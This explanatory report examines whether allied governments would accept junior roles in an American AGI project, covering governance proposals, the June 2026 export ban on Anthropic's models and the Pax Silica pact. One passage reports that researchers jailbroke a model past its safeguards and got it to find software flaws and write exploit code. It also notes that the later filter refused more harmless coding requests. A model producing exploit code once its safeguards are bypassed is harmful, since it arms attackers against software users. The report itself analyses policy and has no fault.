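# Would Allied Governments Accept Junior Partnership in an American AGI Project?

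## What would junior partnership in an American AGI project mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. An American AGI project would be an effort to build AGI that the US federal government directs or controls, either by running the work itself or by acting through companies. Allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union would be junior partners if they got some access, some of the work or a right to consultation, but no veto and no equal share of control.

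No ally appears to have received such an offer publicly, so the evidence on whether allies would accept one is indirect. It consists of what their governments have said about relying on American AI, what they have signed and paid for, and what analysts infer from those statements and actions.

AGI has no settled definition. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) uses roughly the sense given above. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets a harder test in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The system must do essentially all economically useful tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than the people who do them now. A model could outperform every specialist and still fail that test because it cost too much to run. Official American language adds to the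 confusion. In September 2026, according to MundoNow's *Trump Creates New Federal Force for Superintelligence* (2026), President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and ordered federal communications to do the same, though legal definitions did not change. Researchers had long reserved that term for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers have built these models largely by using more compute, the chips and data centres that train and run them. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most customers don't have a copy. Their software sends requests to a model on the owner's machines through an API, a connection the owner can close.

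### What Washington has built so far

Private companies build the American frontier models, and in September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse described federal oversight of them as minimal. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of 24 November, was the government's largest step into the field. It compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but its contents are more modest and do not mention AGI. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents in one platform, and to train models for particular sciences such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

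The programme expanded in July, bringing in other agencies and more than $5 billion in commitments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department alone expected to contribute over $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, and the new list of research challenges included faster design of weapons components. In October eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

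LawAI points out that an executive order cannot itself provide new money or legal authority. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft in November capped funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. An ally's contribution would matter in a budget of that size.

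The November order treats companies and foreign governments very differently. For outside organisations with AI, data or computing to offer, it calls for standard research agreements, model-sharing terms and rules on who owns the resulting inventions. Its only sentence on other countries is that the president's science adviser "shall, to the extent appropriate, identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration". Javaid Iqbal Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, objected to this on behalf of AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. He noted that all 24 organisations that signed up in December 2025 were American, and argued that allies with good quantum and defence research but no comparable supercomputers would slide into "asymmetric dependency".

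Three months after Sofi wrote, Japan became the first international partner in Genesis, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, dated 4 June 2026. Each side plans to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and particle physics, with access to the department's machines and to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* adds that the $500 million includes facilities, data and expertise as well as money, and that under the signed statement each country's researchers can have the same permissions as the other's domestic researchers. The two countries were still discussing how to share important data. Darío Gil, the official who runs Genesis, expected more partners later in the year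 and said they would be "strong allies" that share American values on scientific integrity and democracy.

The Japanese deal is the closest precedent for an ally joining an American national AI programme, and its terms are fairly even. But it covers scientific work, such as joint research on particle accelerators, and gives Tokyo no say over the frontier models that OpenAI or Anthropic train. There is little reason to expect Washington to be as relaxed about permissions if the shared asset were an AGI.

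Washington does not appear to have declared a project to build AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, in a report that Hastings-Woodhouse quotes. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026 is less like such a program than its name suggests. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that its task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts and its dealings with companies and the public. Trump's list of the groups it will deal with includes religious organisations and consumers but no foreign governments.

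### Two designs for bringing allies in

There is no official plan to examine, so the detail has to come from proposals. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The allies he suggests include Britain, EU members such as the Netherlands and France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The partners would pool money for computing clusters that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and use them for training runs on the path to AGI.

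Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme. Allies paid into a US-led project in one of three tiers, which differed in how much they paid, how much technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how early they got the aircraft. The AI project's clusters would be on American soil, under American security. Belfield doesn't expect partners to vote, whether by consensus, simple majority or financial contribution, because each system risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the United States would make decisions itself and either inform or consult its partners. They would negotiate terms before joining and could leave if they disliked the results.

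Either allied users would send requests to the finished model through a central API, or the project would transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each allied country, which could adapt the model and sell access at home. Inspectors would watch the licence holders for copying or dangerous modification, much as nuclear inspectors watch power stations that receive enriched uranium. Belfield gives no formula for dividing the profits, but the United States would have the greatest access and gain the most.

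This design relies heavily on the right to leave, which would weaken as the project succeeded. Belfield imagines a later phase in which chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, while older ones go to licensed users. An ally that left at that point would find it hard to build anything comparable. The Netherlands could still withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but a country that had mainly contributed scientists or money would have less to withdraw.

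Forethought's plan is meant to give allies some control. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and its specifics as almost certainly wrong. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus four countries that matter to chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. France is not included. Taiwan would be left to apply later, in the hope that China might then join too.

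The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, an average of less than 2 per cent each. A further 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they are members, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be allocated according to ownership, except that companies would get none, and profits according to investment. Members would also gain the right to buy frontier chips, and in return would not train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval.

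Most decisions need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision. The United States is the only country that could block one by itself.

The allies' say over major decisions depends almost entirely on that second test. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their voteless shares dropped out of the count, Washington would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could take even the major decisions on its own. An allied negotiator would therefore want the founders' clause in the treaty itself.

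Forethought also proposes physical checks, since a government that had just built AGI might ignore a vote. Half the computing would sit outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If this proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The obvious difficulty is persuading Washington to let foreign leaders switch off its most valuable machines. Forethought answers that allies could bargain as a bloc, and could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold them.

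### A ladder of roles

Between buying American AI and helping to govern it there are several intermediate positions, and an ally can hold more than one.

| Role | What the ally gives | What it gets | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Payment, and often its data | Use of models through an API or cloud service | Price rises, new limits, withdrawal of access |
| Trusted partner | Security assurances acceptable to Washington | Early or restricted models | Loss of its trusted status |
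| Pre-release tester | Expert staff and test results | Early knowledge of what a model can do | Release of the model, or its use by the US government |
| Supplier or host of compute | Chips, machinery, land, electricity | Revenue, jobs, some bargaining power | Choices about what the project trains and who may use it |
| Investor | A share of the cost | Contracts, a place in the queue, perhaps profits | Decisions it dislikes, short of leaving |
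| Voting member | Money, and limits on its own AI development | A formal say, and perhaps part of the weights | Ordinary decisions, and major ones if it stands alone |

Most of these roles already exist in some form, though no ally yet has a vote in an AGI project. The American AI export programme offers foreign buyers finance and a place for their own companies alongside American technology. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before release. Several allies have joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative of December 2025. "Trusted partner" is the vaguest term because the US government does not seem to have published a definition, and a status without published criteria is easy to withdraw.

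A higher place on the ladder brings more formal say, but not always more power. The Dutch government could hurt an American project more by stopping ASML's exports than a small investor could by voting against it. Similarly, an ally that hosts a data centre has physical access to the machines, but if Americans operate it and hold the keys, the ally may only be able to turn off the power.

An ally is a junior partner if it cannot veto decisions, even if it can vote on them. Every ally in Belfield's scheme is junior, including one that pays billions. In Forethought's scheme, a single founder with 2 per cent is junior, but four founders acting together are not, because they can veto a major decision. Britain or Japan might therefore care as much about who else joins as about its own share.

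### Why a government might refuse a role that pays

A junior role could bring cheaper access, contracts and early warning of dangerous capabilities, but it could also give Washington something to take away. Once hospitals, tax offices and cyber defences run on a model hosted on American machines, the threat to cut it off carries more force each year, and Washington can use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, a brief from a Washington think tank that favours close cooperation, calls allied worries about such dependence reasonable and mentions the fear of a "kill switch" used to force a diplomatic agreement. It also observes that, despite these worries, a turn away from American suppliers was still more a risk than a reality as of early 2026.

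Timing makes the problem worse. At the start, an ally provides money, sites or scientists, or gives up its freedom to train large models. It receives most of the benefit after the system works, when the United States needs the ally least. Belfield cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, had no part in the project's decisions, and were denied access to the bomb after the war.

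Refusing to join also carries risks. Forethought argues that countries outside a successful American project would have little control over AGI and little share in its benefits, and at worst would be totally disempowered. Belfield expects allies to prefer joining for reasons of their own. How a cabinet weighs these risks depends a good deal on how likely it thinks the US is to cut off access. In June 2026 the US government provided some evidence on this by briefly closing foreign access to two leading models.

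## What happened when Washington cut off allied access in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block that kind of work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let any foreigner use either model without a licence, and by that night nobody, including Americans, could use them.

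### Eighteen days of controls

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon jailbroke Fable 5, meaning they prompted it in a way that got past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's concerns reached the government. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration felt that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

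Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Lutnick required a licence for access from "any destination worldwide" and for any foreign person "wherever located", so the same rule applied to Britain, Japan and France as to China. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

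Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

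Anthropic disputed the grounds for the cutoff. In its own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have published any evidence against it. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the department, judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

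Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

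American organisations therefore got Mythos 5 back first. When the controls ended, the licence requirement ended too, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's foreign members.

Most allies lost little in practice. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that no European bank had Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. The same ban would do far more harm once public services depended on such a model.

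### The letter and the law behind it

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department normally publishes a rule that applies to everyone, but here it used an "is-informed" letter, notifying one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

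The Commerce Department interpreted its export rules more broadly than it had before. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights. It also treated using the model through an API as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software on someone else's server is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying rules about hostile intelligence services to all foreigners.

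Allied ministries that buy American AI through an API can no longer assume, as they reasonably could until 12 June, that export controls do not concern them. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the directive soon afterwards, so the court may never rule on that question.

Lutnick kept considerable discretion. In his 26 June letter he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". In the final letter, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reconsider if Anthropic breaks those commitments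 or if circumstances change. Allied users could therefore lose access again because of the conduct of a company their governments do not control.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to promise a gentler approach. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models perform in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with it to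 choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order does not define a trusted partner. It links early access to the security of critical infrastructure and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators. It does not mention allied governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also does not define "covered frontier model." Because the benchmark is classified, an ally may be unable to tell whether the model it wants is covered, let alone how to qualify for it.

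The choice of agencies adds to the difficulty. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the order for relying on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, only a supporting role. CAISI is the closest American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, so the office that allied testers would most naturally deal with also has only a small role.

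Trump's order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks later, Commerce imposed a licence. The two can be reconciled because the order also preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which Commerce claimed to be using. The disclaimer therefore did not guarantee companies or allies free access.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, argues that the system is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners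 whose names it had shared with officials. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). He wrote that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some details are known. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies models before their public release, though outsiders are unsure how it works. Washington also restricted British testing of unreleased models for a time in the autumn, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI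 Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### What allied governments said

The ban came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France. Allied leaders there asked Washington for access and, often in the same speech, said they would depend less on Washington.

European leaders asked directly for access. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the leaders and technology executives that it was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and America for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted "intensive co-ordination" with Washington and said the technology should be available to all countries. The EU was also seeking access to Mythos to study its implications.

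French President Emmanuel Macron was blunter. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), he described the ban as "strictly nationalist", though he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models. He said he had pleaded with Washington not to keep the technology to itself, and warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched access off like a light. He proposed cooperation between security agencies, beginning with "a smooth government-to-government relationship". That would be a fairly modest role, since he asked for no share of control over how Americans build the models.

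Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, and Merz said Europe needed to catch up. According to Semafor, the Commission first responded that the decision underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". Canada's leader argued that the decision showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American firms, but this statement does not commit Ottawa to a particular project.

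Some of the programmes that commentators connect with the ban predate it. The Commission presented its package on technological sovereignty earlier in June. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, lists schemes meant to reduce dependence on the United States, including the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA. Both were also under way before the ban, and PROQCIMA is for quantum computers. The ban may have made such spending easier to defend at home.

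Prime Ministers Sanae Takaichi of Japan and Keir Starmer of Britain and President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea were all at Evian, but the summit reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and The National quote none of them on the ban. They may have objected in private, as governments that rely on American protection often do.

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Lutnick's letter made no exception for Britain. According to Semafor, Washington worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. If that is right, a country's alliance with the United States may not be enough to clear its companies for access. Japan and Britain each sent an AI executive to the summit, and both governments joined the G7's common statements on AI.

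### The trusted-partner talks at Evian

The idea of an exemption for "trusted partners" came out of the summit. Several delegations discussed it with Lutnick at the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. One of Reuters' diplomatic sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington cleared Germany as a country, Berlin might have some say over which German bodies used the models, whereas clearing companies one at a time would leave Washington to choose among Germany's firms.

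Accounts differ on who proposed the "trusted partner" scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* says allied representatives raised the idea with Lutnick, while Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*, which summarises the Financial Times' first report, says Lutnick discussed the proposal with European diplomats. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) calls it a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. Citing rivalry with China, the allies argued that shared access would help them strengthen their cyber defences, and one source told reporters that trusted partners should exchange innovations if they did not want China to catch up.

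Macron raised the idea with technology companies as well as governments. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he discussed options with Amodei and planned meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta. A White House official said Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

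The summit ended on 17 June without an agreement. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI, and that the access scheme was still under discussion. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) attributes the outcome partly to France's decision to keep off the agenda subjects on which Washington would not engage, including broad governance of digital technology. Macron said he expected progress within weeks. In mid-July, Bitter still described the scheme only as a reported initiative.

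There is no public sign that Washington adopted a trusted-partner scheme for countries. Once Lutnick lifted the controls, allies had no ban to seek an exemption from, and the pressure for a deal probably eased. The American programme for companies kept the term. In November, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks against risks involving China, but protecting supply chains does not guarantee access to models.

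### Was American access unreliable, or was this a quarrel with one company?

The ban was arguably a brief and clumsy security measure against Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after tense talks over how the military could use its AI, and Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the ban "entirely arbitrary" and says it is hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

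Washington's treatment of OpenAI in mid-June supports this reading. The Financial Times described GPT-5.5 as about as advanced as Mythos, yet the Commerce Department did not restrict it, and OpenAI was in the process of giving it to NATO and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and Washington does not seem to have asked any ally for a concession in return for restoring it. The episode is therefore poor evidence for the fear that the United States would use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement.

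OpenAI had no public feud with the administration comparable to Anthropic's, yet the White House still asked it to hold GPT-5.6 back from most customers. The request was milder than the order to Anthropic, and it delayed a broad launch by less than two weeks. But two companies with very different relations with Washington met the same objection within a month, which suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes that worry as misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. Concern about cyber capabilities is likely to return with each stronger model, even if the feud with Anthropic ends, and an AGI would make it acute.

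The ban shows that American access was unreliable in a limited sense. Washington wasn't trying to keep AI from its allies for good, and it reversed itself in eighteen days. But it cut them off without notice, gave them no exemption or means of appeal, and cleared American organisations first when it relented. War on the Rocks gives Washington a reason for restraint, which is that each unpredictable pause may push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. That gives allies some protection while such substitutes exist, but it would give them much less if an American project pulled far ahead.

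The governments that complained most loudly still asked for access, so the ban did not persuade them to do without American models. But it weakened the assumption that an ally could rely on a commercial contract for continued access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration. Allied governments are not parties to that truce, and Lutnick's published commitments do not require him to warn them before he ends it.

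## What have allies already agreed to by joining Pax Silica?

Six months before the June ban, allies had begun joining Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. The US State Department founded it, convenes its summits and drafts letters about what membership means. Of the agreements that a large group of allies has signed, it comes closest to a junior role in American AI policy, though it isn't an AGI project.

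Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. According to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he signed the founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain. The State Department said the initiative aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", which VOA explains as reliance on suppliers who could use it to pressure a country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that for the State Department, Pax Silica was always more about AI than semiconductors. The Indian press largely took it for a pact about chips, as the name suggests.

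India joined in the following months. Ten more countries signed at a second summit on 25 June 2026, and IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands among them. The European Commission signed for the EU that week, after France initially objected. By September there were 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

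### What the founding declaration asks of members

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is just over a page long and mostly uses noncommittal verbs such as "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Members favour joint work on every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies". The US government presumably had China in mind, but an ally could apply the phrase to its own dependence on American cloud companies.

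The passages closest to obligations concern protection. Members agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" to keep sensitive technology and critical infrastructure out of the wrong hands. In practice that would mean export controls and screening of foreign investors. Members also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices such as dumping. The declaration sets up no council, budget or voting procedure, and has no rules on disputes, expulsion or withdrawal.

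The word "respective" leaves each government with its own rules. The Netherlands signed in June, but in December it still strongly opposed the MATCH Act, a US bill that would further restrict what ASML can sell and service in China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Joining Pax Silica evidently did not commit the Dutch to accept American export policy.

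Before joining, several European governments asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening. The Commission consulted the State Department and confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding, as Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining and wanted the EU to present a united front to Washington.

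National ambassadors in Brussels then approved membership on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the lack of a European Parliament debate and of a published impact assessment. The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was already in force when the Commission signed later that month. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier justified signing by citing the need to secure Europe's semiconductors, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026).

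### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full with the State Department's statement. The declaration uses Trump's term "super intelligence", but according to a footnote, this means artificial intelligence for some participants.

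It mainly defines what members should protect. The first category, sensitive technologies, covers goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. An item qualifies if hostile actors who stole or illicitly acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the members. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer or misuse would put members' security at significant risk. The text does not mention model weights, but they would probably qualify.

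The second category is critical infrastructure, which covers the ports, transport, communications and energy systems that AI supply chains rely on, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The danger may be disruption, hostile control, or exposure of the data passing through these systems.

The signatories call safeguarding all this "a shared endeavor". They don't commit to passing a law, stopping a particular export or reporting to one another, and a member that did nothing would face no penalty. They also don't specify who decides whether a technology is sensitive. If Washington deemed a frontier model sensitive, the declaration wouldn't require Britain or Japan to do the same. But they would have no basis in the text for demanding access to the model, and they would already have agreed that software and knowledge can be dangerous enough to withhold.

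Any firmer commitments would have to come from working groups. The declaration only resolves to create some, and the State Department's statement proposes five:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation across the layers of AI
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The first group follows up on a separate statement from the June summit, in which nearly three dozen countries favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The hubs are meant to attract AI-related investment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact*. The fifth group looks like the most likely place to discuss how allies should guard advanced models. Judging by their titles, none of the five agendas includes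 building such models together.

Helberg expected more Europeans to sign within days. Anews, citing the Financial Times, lists Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission. There seems to be no later report that any of them signed. Helberg briefed Asia-Pacific reporters on 1 December, and the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *헬버그 미 국무차관 "'팍스 실리카'는 미래 결정할 자유 위한 것"*, still describes a declaration by ten countries. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published two days later by Bureaucracy Times, a small site, gives the same number.

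That is weak evidence of a refusal. Both outlets may have been describing the original ceremony, and the Dutch have been slow before. Digital Policy Alert lists the Netherlands among the countries that announced the founding declaration in December 2025, six months before the country signed. But Helberg's forecast is not enough to count the four as signatories.

### The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives"

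Neither declaration addresses whether a member may join other groups, but an unpublished State Department letter from August would restrict it. Reuters, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, reported on a draft addressed to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement on AI policy. The draft describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and bars signatories from joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

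The immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups, and an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". But The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* points out that the draft never names China.

Brookings sees that omission as a problem for allies. The wording is broad enough to cover parallel efforts unrelated to Beijing, including a pooled effort in which several allies build AI together without American leadership. Governments in Tokyo, Seoul, Berlin and Brussels would have to ask whether Pax Silica is compatible with building any independent capacity together.

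The wording leaves some room because it covers only initiatives that are duplicative and also have expectations that conflict with American ones. If Japan, Germany and South Korea built a shared computing cluster and guarded it by rules as strict as Washington's, their project might duplicate American work without conflicting with it. But Washington would be interpreting its own phrase, and an administration that disliked the project could find a conflict in almost anything, such as a rule favouring European suppliers.

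The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether officials might still change it. The department would not comment. There is no public sign that any ally received the letter. Exclusion from the coalition is the only penalty Reuters mentions, and the founding declaration has no procedure for expelling a member, so Washington would have to improvise one.

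Losing a place in Pax Silica would not hurt a rich ally much. Brookings thinks the greater threat to a pooled effort would be American pressure outside the initiative, such as licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. The letter would matter mainly as a warning that Washington was prepared to use such measures.

European leaders do not seem to have been deterred so far. In early December President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted a summit in Paris where eight companies, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens, formed a coalition to reduce Europe's reliance on the United States and China. According to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, the leaders of Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a joint commitment there. Helberg had expected these three countries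 to sign the San Francisco text. The coalition only partly tests the American position, because a group of companies is less obviously a rival than a new organisation of states would be.

### What members give and receive

All members give political support and promise in general terms to cooperate on protecting technology. Their other contributions depend on what each country has. Kazakhstan has critical minerals. Israel offers its experience in defence and cybersecurity, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The EU is due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, but it agreed to that in a trade deal with Washington rather than through Pax Silica.

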